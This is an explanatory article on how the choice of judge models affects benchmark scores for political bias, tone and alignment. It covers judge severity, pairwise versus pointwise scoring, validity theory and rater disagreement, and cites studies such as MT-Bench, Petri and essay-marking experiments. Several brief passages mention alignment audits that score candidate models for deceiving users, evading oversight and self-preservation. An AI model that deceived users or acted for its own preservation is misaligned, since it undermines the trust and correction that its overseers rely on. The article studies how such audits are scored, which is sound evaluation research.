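# How the choice of judge models affects benchmark scores for bias, tone and alignment

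## How do models score other models on bias, tone and alignment?

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, scores the output of another. The method is common in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The model that gives the scores is called the judge, and the model being tested is the candidate. Several judges whose verdicts are combined into one score form a panel.

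Benchmarks use judge models to score qualities that a program cannot check against a list of right answers. One such quality is political bias, which means treating opposing views differently. Tone is how an answer sounds to its reader, such as warm, hostile or dismissive. Alignment is broader and covers whether a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend, without deceiving users or evading oversight.

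A score for bias, tone or alignment depends on both the candidate model's answers and the model that judges them. Judges can be strict or lenient, and they can favor some candidates. How much the judge affects the score matters because developers rely on such scores when they assess their own models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that an automated audit with a model judge has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

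### Qualities without an answer key

Most benchmarks still avoid the need for a judge, for at least some of their scoring, by asking questions with one right answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. The sample ends in 2024, so it misses the last two years.

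Exact matching can't score even-handedness, because nobody can write down the one neutral answer to a question about abortion or policing. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible even in theory, because a moderate opinion between left and right is also a political position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which presents a benchmark for even-handedness, acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Alignment is no easier to score. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the announcement of the audit tool mentioned above, calls "misaligned behavior" inherently subjective and says reasonable people are likely to disagree about it.

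Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE do not help much, because they count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model judges, concludes that such measures perform poorly on open-ended tasks. Two fair summaries of the same dispute may have almost no phrases in common, and one loaded adjective can spoil an answer that otherwise matches the reference almost word for word. Human raters can notice the adjective, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

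MT-Bench is the usual starting point for model judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted that users strongly preferred chatbots tuned on human feedback to the untuned models they were built on, though the two scored almost the same on standard knowledge tests. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 judged the answers. Other groups were already trying model judges, as Zheng and colleagues had in an earlier blog post, but by their account nobody had studied the approach systematically.

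Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of the opening questions, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. The study tested helpfulness and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, largely neglected safety. They expected that a modified prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but did not test this. Later benchmarks adopted the method, but the 85% agreement cannot be assumed to hold for them.

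Few studies check their model judge against human judgments for their own task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgments. The paper also notes that the field has no standard for designing a judge.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

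A judge normally receives the prompt given to the candidate, the candidate's answer, and a rubric, which is a written instruction on what to look for and how to score it. The MT-Bench rubric is a short instruction to be impartial, consider six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), and give a brief explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) is simpler. It lists four qualities to consider and requires only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

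Rubrics for bias are longer because the word "bias" alone is too vague. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) splits political bias into five axes. Two of them largely concern tone. User invalidation is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's own phrase in scare quotes, and user escalation is language that amplifies the slant of the question. The other three are personal political expression, one-sided coverage, and refusal to engage without a valid reason. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, lists the problems it finds on each axis, scores each axis, and then gives the answer a final score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

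Some judges return more than a number. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a benchmark on international conflicts, the judge reads two responses together and scores five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. It must support each score with quotes from both responses, name the country that any inconsistency favours, and label refusals. The Petri judge reads a whole conversation between the candidate and an "auditor", a separate model that plays the user and sets up the scenario. It extracts passages from the transcript, then scores up to 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic found that extracting passages first made the judge invent fewer details.

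Small changes in format can affect scores. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judge models to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing only the rating scale shifted the gap between judge and human ratings by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a common 1–7 scale.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Li and colleagues write the judging process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is an answer and R is the result. In pointwise judging, n = 1 and the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise judging, n = 2 and the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie.

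Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten candidates to 190 with twenty. Scoring each candidate separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows that judges can miss fine differences when they score responses separately. It tests whether judges can tell a proper use of a user's personal history from a clumsy one, using 403 pairs that each contain one right response and one flawed response. When five judge models scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, the right response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and the lower score in about 1%. When the same judges compared the two responses directly, they chose the right one in 89.0% of cases.

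Comparing answers side by side helps a judge detect smaller differences, including ones that should not affect its verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distractor features to weaker answers. These are surface attributes that judges like but that have nothing to do with quality. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their positions, its verdict stayed the same in just 65.0% of cases. That test was deliberately hard, and on the more distinct pairs of *PersEvalBench* the judges kept their choice in 90.5% of cases.

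Anthropic's bias benchmark combines pairwise comparison with individual scoring. A candidate model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for a party's healthcare policy and one to argue for its rival's. The judge compares the two answers. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains that the judge can rate the first as better, the second as better, or both as similarly helpful, and only the last option counts as even-handed. Each candidate gets its own score because the judge compares only that candidate's answers.

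### From single scores to a ranking

One verdict on one answer means little, so benchmarks average. A category is a group of items, or one criterion of the rubric, that goes by a single name such as "bias" or "tone". If a category has I items and J judges, and s(i, j) is the score that judge j gives to the candidate's answer on item i, then the category mean is

category mean = sum of all s(i, j) ÷ (I × J).

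The benchmark computes this figure for each candidate and ranks the candidates by it. MT-Bench uses one judge to score 160 answers per candidate, two for each question. On its ten-point scale, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Anthropic collected far more scores in its pilot study with Petri, which tested 14 candidates using 111 scenarios, five auditors and five judges. That makes 2,775 scores per candidate on every dimension.

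Anthropic's even-handedness measure instead uses yes-or-no verdicts. A model's score is the percentage of 1,350 prompt pairs for which the judge found its two responses similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the six models scored. Anthropic treats the top four as similar, which is sensible because only three points separate them, but a reader who sees only the sorted list may conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most even-handed.

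Every such average also depends on how its parts are weighted. Anthropic counted all pairs equally but notes that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle political and election information, takes a majority vote of three judges on each yes-or-no question, turns the votes into pass rates, and averages these by rubric. Its final index uses a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven performance. A candidate with 90 on one part and 40 on another would get 60 instead of the 65 that an ordinary average would give.

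### Reliability and validity

Two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity, help describe what can go wrong. Reliability is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated. A kitchen scale is reliable if it gives the same reading each time for the same bag of flour. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, the quality the test is meant to capture. A written theory test has poor validity as a measure of driving skill, since a person can get full marks without being able to drive.

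Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt. They measured how often its verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions, and they cautioned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models from three companies to score the political bias of a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control response, on a scale where positive numbers mean left and zero means neutral. The left-leaning response averaged 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, so the judges ordered them correctly. The balanced response averaged 15.5 rather than zero, and the judges agreed closely, with a standard deviation of only 1.59 across the scores. With one control response of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether the judges misplaced the centre or the "balanced" text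 leaned a little left. Similarly, even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

For this reason, many benchmark authors ask readers to look at differences between scores and ignore their absolute levels. Anthropic describes Petri scores as meaningful mainly in relative terms. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which averages three judges, reports how far a candidate's stance moves from its own baseline once the user reveals an identity or an opinion. If a judge reads every answer as ten points too far left, subtracting the baseline removes that error. This assumes, as the paper states, that a judge's bias stays roughly the same across conditions.

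### An invented panel of three judges

An invented example helps show what averaging removes and what it leaves in place. Suppose there are three families of models, each from a different developer, and each family supplies one model as a judge and another as a candidate. Judges A, B and C score candidates a, b and c for even-handedness from 0 to 100. A and a are from the same family, as are B and b, and C and c. The candidates' true even-handedness is 70 for a, 72 for b and 70 for c.

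The judges differ in severity, which is a judge's general tendency to score all candidates low or high. Judge A scores 10 points too low, judge C scores 10 points too high, and judge B does neither. Every judge also shows family preference by adding 6 points to candidates from its own family. The scores have no random error. Judge A therefore scores candidate a, from its own family, at 70 − 10 + 6 = 66 and candidate b, from another family, at 72 − 10 = 62.

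| | Candidate a | Candidate b | Candidate c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Judge A | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Judge B | 70 | 78 | 70 |
| Judge C | 80 | 82 | 86 |
| Panel mean | 72 | 74 | 72 |

Candidate a would rank as the most even-handed if judge A were the benchmark's only judge, and candidate c would if judge C were. Judge B correctly ranks candidate b first, but gives it a lead of 8 points when the true lead is 2.

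The panel of all three judges gets the ranking and the size of the lead right, but every mean is 2 points too high. The means are 72, 74 and 72, while the true qualities are 70, 72 and 70. The severities of judges A and C, −10 and +10, cancel out. The error comes from the family bonus, because each candidate receives 6 extra points from the one judge in its own family, which adds 2 points to its mean across the three judges. In a real benchmark the true qualities are unknown, and this error could not be detected from the nine scores alone.

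## What would a correct score be when people disagree?

The invented panel included true scores, but it is not obvious what the true scores would be for a real benchmark of political bias. If six in ten readers find an answer slanted and the others find it fair, the correct result could be "slanted", "60% slanted" or something else. Nobody can measure a judge's error without first deciding which result is correct.

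### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) distinguishes three accounts and asks which suits language models. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning, but the accounts also apply to a political-bias score.

The causal account of validity, set out by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues in 2004, requires that the attribute being measured exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A political-bias score would be valid if candidates really had political leanings and those leanings produced the scores. When a benchmark switches judges and an unchanged candidate's score moves, something other than the candidate's leanings caused the change. Freiesleben doubts that the causal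 account can work for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess such an attribute. Research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris. A defender of the account could reply that bias belongs to the answers and not to the model. That is a natural reply for a bias benchmark, but it requires a text's slant to exist independently of the readers who disagree about it.

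In the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane refined, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94% for even-handedness directly supports a conclusion about one judge's verdicts on 1,350 pairs of prompts. To conclude that supporters of both parties would find its answers equally helpful, people need evidence that the judge's verdicts match those of the supporters. To conclude that a school can use the model in civics lessons, they need further evidence, such as that pupils ask questions similar to the prompts. This advice is practical, but Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in working out what the construct is. A developer could follow it and still not know whether "bias" includes a dismissive tone.

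Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the accounts, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of constructs, observable measures and the relations that a theory predicts between them. A test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts. Freiesleben turns this into four steps, which for political bias might look like this:

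1. Define the network. Political bias could consist of the five axes in OpenAI's rubric. The designers might expect it to go with distrust among readers on the disfavoured side, and to be unrelated to the length of an answer.
2. Build a test for each part. The items should represent the political questions that people ask (content validity). Two independently built tests of one-sided coverage should give similar results (concurrent validity), and the scores should predict an outcome that matters in practice, such as complaints from users (criterion validity).
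3. Combine the parts into a weighted score and compare it with scores for other constructs. It should correlate with the related ones (convergent analysis) and not with the unrelated ones (discriminant analysis). A bias score that mostly follows answer length would fail.
4. Resolve conflicts. If the correlations do not come out as predicted, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and the data alone do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

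For reasoning, Freiesleben can use a well-tested theory of human abilities. It is less clear which theory could be used for political bias. A person's view on taxes often helps predict their view on immigration, but a language model's answers may not follow the same pattern.

Correlations can also mislead. Borsboom and his colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and Freiesleben replies only that a valid test should at least show them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that when researchers apply statistical models from psychology to benchmark results, the "capability" they extract is often little more than a stand-in for model size, because size strongly predicts performance. Two bias benchmarks could correlate for the same reason, or because they share a judge whose preferences affect both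 sets of scores. A check on concurrent validity therefore needs different judges as well as different questions.

### What benchmark designers check in practice

Few benchmarks come close to this standard. Bean and colleagues ran a keyword search on 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences. This left 2,189, which GPT-4o mini screened down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about what each one claims to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

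Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. The reviewers classed 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks often measured contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which a test of concurrent validity requires. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the articles.

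These percentages are rough, because the reviewers did not always agree either. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is weak evidence about tests like Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers of benchmarks with subjective labels describe their raters, look for differences between groups of raters, and use metrics that preserve the variation in the ratings. They note that bias benchmarks in particular depend on ideas of harm and bias that vary between cultures.

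### Why raters disagree

Whether variation in people's ratings is worth preserving depends on its cause. Suppose a user asks if rent control helps tenants. The candidate model writes three paragraphs on the housing shortages that rent control may cause and one on the tenants it protects from sudden rent rises. Six of the ten people who rate the answer call it one-sided.

Some of the other four may have skimmed it. Careless rating is an error that more raters or a second look will usually reduce. Judge models have a similar problem, because the same judge can change its rating from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. These changes don't represent a second point of view.

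The rubric may also be unclear, for example about whether "one-sided" refers to the space each view gets or only to views the answer leaves out. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two versions of this problem. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". In both cases a single rater may see two labels as correct. A clearer rubric would remove some of this disagreement.

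Finally, raters may read the answer carefully, understand the rubric the same way and still disagree. One may think the supply of housing matters most, while another may care more about security for people who already have a home. A new rubric can settle this only if its author takes a side.

Any of these causes can produce the same six-to-four split, so one round of voting isn't enough to distinguish them. Asking the same people again after a week would help, since careless errors should change more than values do. Rewriting the rubric and repeating the test would show how much of the split came from the wording.

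The cause of people's disagreement also affects how to read a judge's failures. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of six models on ten annotation tasks, in which the models did poorly where people also often disagreed. If the disagreement came from careless labelling, the scores may have understated the models' accuracy. If it came from differing values, any single reference label would have counted some reasonable verdicts as mistakes.

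### Ratings from people of different backgrounds

Many datasets are built around a clear yes or no for each item, which hides who disagreed with whom. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduces Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES), a collection of safety ratings for conversations with AI systems that keeps this information. Many people rate each conversation, and the dataset records details such as their gender, age group, and race or ethnicity. It stores each group's votes as a distribution, so researchers can test how different ways of combining them change the result. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which uses DICES as an example, adds that the raters are demographically balanced and the ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

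The majority label can depend on how many raters come from each group. In an invented example, 30% of group X and 80% of group Y consider an answer unsafe. If each group supplies half the raters, 55% of the votes are for "unsafe", so that becomes the majority label. If group X supplies 70% of the raters, the figure falls to 45% and the label becomes "safe", even though opinion within each group is the same. A judge model that learned to match the first label would be wrong by the second.

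Two groups with the same values may still give different ratings because one recognises a slang term or historical reference that the other misses. In that case, more context could close the gap.

### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

Raters usually have to pick one label even when they think two are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. They compare forced choice, where the rater picks a single label, with response sets, where the rater picks every label that could reasonably apply. The response set for a yes-or-no question can be yes, no, or both.

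To see how this can affect the choice of a judge, suppose a developer wants to know how many of 100 answers a reasonable reader could call biased. People find 40 of the answers clearly biased and 30 clearly fair. They consider both labels defensible for the other 30, but if they have to choose, they give the candidate the benefit of the doubt and pick "fair". Judges P and Q get all the clear cases right and differ only on the 30 disputed answers:

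| Ratings of the 30 disputed answers | One label | All defensible labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | fair | biased, fair |
| Judge P | fair | fair |
| Judge Q | biased | biased, fair |

Judge Q is the better choice, although a standard check would select judge P. If everyone gives one label, P agrees with people on all 100 answers and Q on only 70. But a reasonable reader could call 70 of the answers biased, and P finds only 40. Q, asked for all defensible labels, finds all 70. Q would also suit a developer who wanted to count only the 40 clearly biased answers, because "biased" is the only label it gives them.

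Guerdan and colleagues prove, within their model of how raters choose, that forced choices reveal which sets of answers raters consider reasonable only if the task is "fully specified". For a yes-or-no question, this means adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without such an option, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same votes, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not help. For example, an even split could come from two camps that are each certain, or from raters who all accept both labels and choose at random.

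Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. When the judges were measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions. The final conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports that judges selected by forced choice perform up to 31% worse. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, the same judge ranked first both on a standard agreement measure and on accuracy in estimating how often a label applied.

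The human response sets in these experiments were partly hypothetical, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the judge models, which could give both forced choices and response sets. For the fluency of summaries, for example, these values ran from 0.1 to 0.53 across the judges. The results therefore show how much damage forced choice could do if people resemble the models in this respect, but not how often that damage occurs.

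The framework applies to yes-or-no questions like those in *Polistemics*, but not to continuous scales like OpenAI's score from 0 to 1. Developers who already have forced-choice data may not need to start again, because in the experiments, 100 paired ratings in both formats were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

### The majority view or the spread of views

Even careful raters with a clear rubric can still disagree when their values differ, so a benchmark's designers must decide what the score should estimate in those cases.

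One option is to use the majority view, which gives each item a single label. This is convenient for filters and rankings, and it removes careless errors as long as they are scattered and uncommon. A company with a broad user base can also defend the label as the verdict most of its users would give. But a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as 99 to 1, and the label can depend on whom the designers recruit. A minority may also lose every vote on the topics that affect it most.

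The other option is to estimate the spread of views. Researchers call this approach perspectivism, and its supporters treat disagreement as information to keep when they train and test models. The spread contains more information than the majority view, which can be calculated from it. But estimating the spread costs more, because every item needs many ratings. The spread also includes any effects of raters' carelessness and confusion, which a judge should not imitate. If the benchmark feeds a filter or a ranking, someone must still turn the spread into a decision.

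"Agrees with humans" means something different under each option. For example, 60% of raters called the answer on rent control one-sided. A judge that always returns "one-sided" agrees with humans perfectly if the target is the majority label, but is 40 percentage points off if the target is the spread of ratings. A judge that returns "one-sided" in 60% of repeated runs matches the spread exactly, but any single run has a 40% chance of missing the majority label.

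A common measure of the distance between two spreads is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all labels k of p(k) × ln[p(k) ÷ q(k)],

where p(k) is the share of people who choose label k and q(k) is the judge's share. For the rent-control answer, a judge that splits 60–40 scores 0, which is a perfect match, and one that splits 80–20 scores about 0.10. The divergence grows without limit as the judge's share for the minority label approaches zero.

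A single model has to be run repeatedly to produce a spread of judgments. Guerdan and colleagues used ten runs per item. But a 60–40 split across runs could mean either that the answer is disputed or that the judge is inconsistent.

The choice of target also matters for the MT-Bench result, in which GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another. A judge can achieve this by always giving the majority label. Suppose again that people split 60–40. Such a judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Exceeding the human agreement rate therefore doesn't establish that a judge is at least as good as a human judge, or that it can represent the minority view.

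Some researchers would reject both targets. Baltes and colleagues describe an interpretivist view of qualitative analysis, which holds that comparing one analyst's work with another's cannot measure the quality of either. They contrast it with a realist view, which holds that agreement between several people, models and other sources of data increases confidence in a finding but does not prove that any one judge is valid. The realist view fits benchmarks better, since scoring answers for bias requires assuming that some are more biased than others.

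The majority's rating is a risky standard for political bias. If most raters lean the same way, an answer that shares their lean may look neutral to them, and the judge that best matches the majority will reproduce that lean. Reporting ratings by group would reveal the problem. Suppose 10% of left-leaning readers and 60% of right-leaning readers call one answer one-sided, while 35% of each group say so about another. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is 35% for both answers, but only the first divides readers along political lines. A split vote among judge models is not enough to make them a substitute for these groups, because models may disagree for reasons unrelated to why people do.

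## How differently do judges score the same answers?

Judge models can disagree simply because some are stricter than others. In the invented panel, this difference in strictness puts the scores of judges A and C 20 points apart on a 100-point scale. Real judges can differ by just as much, and the most common check on a judge does not detect it.

### Why correlation misses severity

Researchers often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. The Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

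r = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²],

where x is the human score for an answer, y is the judge's score for the same answer, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If a judge takes 30 points off every answer, its average also falls by 30. Each difference y − ȳ stays the same, and so does r.

Suppose people score three answers 50, 60 and 80. One judge gives the same scores, and another scores each answer 30 points lower, at 20, 30 and 50. Both judges' scores have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, but with a pass mark of 55 the first judge passes two answers and the second passes none. Their rank correlations are also the same, because both judges put the answers in the same order. Measures of exact agreement fall when a judge is too strict, but they also fall for other reasons and do not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

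### The many-facet Rasch model

Human examiners differ in severity too, and educational testing has a standard way to measure it, the many-facet Rasch model. For a judge choosing between two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model is

ln[P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives the higher of the two scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, define the four terms on the right:

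- θ is the quality of the answer. Better answers make the higher score more likely.
- ρ is the severity of the judge. Stricter judges make it less likely.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Even a good answer may struggle to get full marks for "depth", for example.
- τ(c) is the threshold between the two scores. Moving from 4 to 5 may take more than moving from 3 to 4.

If θ = 1.5, ρ = 0, δ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the right side is 0 and the two scores are equally likely. A judge with a severity of 1 would lower the right side to −1 and pick the higher of the two scores only 27% of the time.

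Software finds the values that best predict all the scores. The estimate of each answer's quality (θ) adjusts for who scored it and on which criterion, and the estimate of each judge's severity (ρ) adjusts for the answers it scored. Severity needs a zero point, such as the average human rater, because adding 1 to every θ and every ρ would leave the predictions unchanged.

The basic model assumes that a judge is equally strict with every answer. To test how much this leaves out, Cong and colleagues fitted one model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings from 17 small open-weight judges, then measured how far individual ratings fell from the model's predictions. The rank correlation between people and judge models was 0.37 for the quality of the summaries, but only 0.09 for where the large deviations occurred. When Cong and colleagues kept only the expert raters and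 the larger judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for deviations stayed at 0.09. Adjusting for severity therefore does not make judge models' ratings deviate in the same cases as people's.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how severely judge models score student essays, using hypotheses and an analysis fixed before the data were collected. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 essays in English. The twelfth did not because its provider withdrew access during the study. Each judge scored each essay three times.

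The judges' average scores for the ENEM essays ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores ranged only from .47 to .56. Half of the judges are shown here:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
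| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the essays an average of 147 points too low if the human scores are right. Those scores came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters. The 219-point gap between the judges does not depend on whether the human scores are right. It also does not depend on the Rasch model, because plain averages put the judges in the same order.

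Two trained raters scored each English essay, so the judges can be compared with people. On the four sets of essays, the two raters' averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15–33%. Eleven judges will tend to have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which depend less on the number of raters. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

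Severity also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli rephrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in almost the same order from strict to lenient (a rank agreement of .89, where 1 is identical). For the English rubric, agreement was only .56. On two of the English essay sets, all eleven judges were also harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which compressed the scale. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

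A new version of a judge can be much stricter or more lenient than the last. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three changes that Sunkavalli tested moved scores by +45, −19 and −71. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli used the judges through a hosted service, so part of each shift could come from the way the service ran the model. Whatever the cause, a candidate that gave identical answers before and after a judge update could appear to have become much worse.

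Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. He expected that adjusting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but the largest reversal was .029 on his agreement measure and would have had to exceed .107 to stand out from chance. This result concerns the ranking of judges, not whether severity changes the ranking of candidates. A constant severity can't change the candidates' ranking in a crossed design, where every judge scores every candidate on every item, but it can if different judges score different candidates.

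When the judge's version changed, its agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same while severity shifted. Tracking a judge's agreement with people would therefore give a benchmark's maintainers some warning, but they would still need to work out which way the scores had moved.

### What anchor essays repaired

After the planned analysis, Sunkavalli tested a way to correct the judges' scores. He measured how far each judge was from the human scores on a small set of essays, called anchors, and subtracted the average difference from the judge's other scores. The root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors and 160 with a hundred. Fitting a straight line instead of subtracting a constant reduced it to 154, though the study could not clearly show that either method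 was better. Most of the error remained, because judges also disagree with people about individual essays.

The gain was larger for decisions based on a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration and 10% after it. But wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge would not have corrected its severity, because every repeat shares it.

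Anchors worked best against changes in the judge's version. Calibrating each version separately on a hundred essays reduced the apparent 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing. Scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions of a judge was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, required about a hundred essays.

Marking an essay is a different task from judging tone or political bias. ENEM has an official rubric, and students, not language models, wrote the essays. The 219-point spread shows that judges can differ widely in severity even when their correlations are similar, but it can't be converted into points on a bias benchmark. Sunkavalli also found that a judge's severity changed between the two essay collections, which is a reason to measure it again for each new task.

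### Severity in ratings of hate speech

Hate speech is closer to tone and bias, because people often disagree about what counts. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a collection of social media comments that thousands of people had rated on ten items, ranging from mild disrespect to calls for genocide. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate comments from the same collection, then placed the language models on the human scale with the many-facet Rasch model. People wrote the comments, so this is still not a test of models judging other models.

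A higher score here means a more hateful comment. A "severe" rater in the Rasch sense gives low scores, so it is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52). Likewise, a higher number on OpenAI's political-bias score means more bias, so a severe judge would make a candidate model look better.

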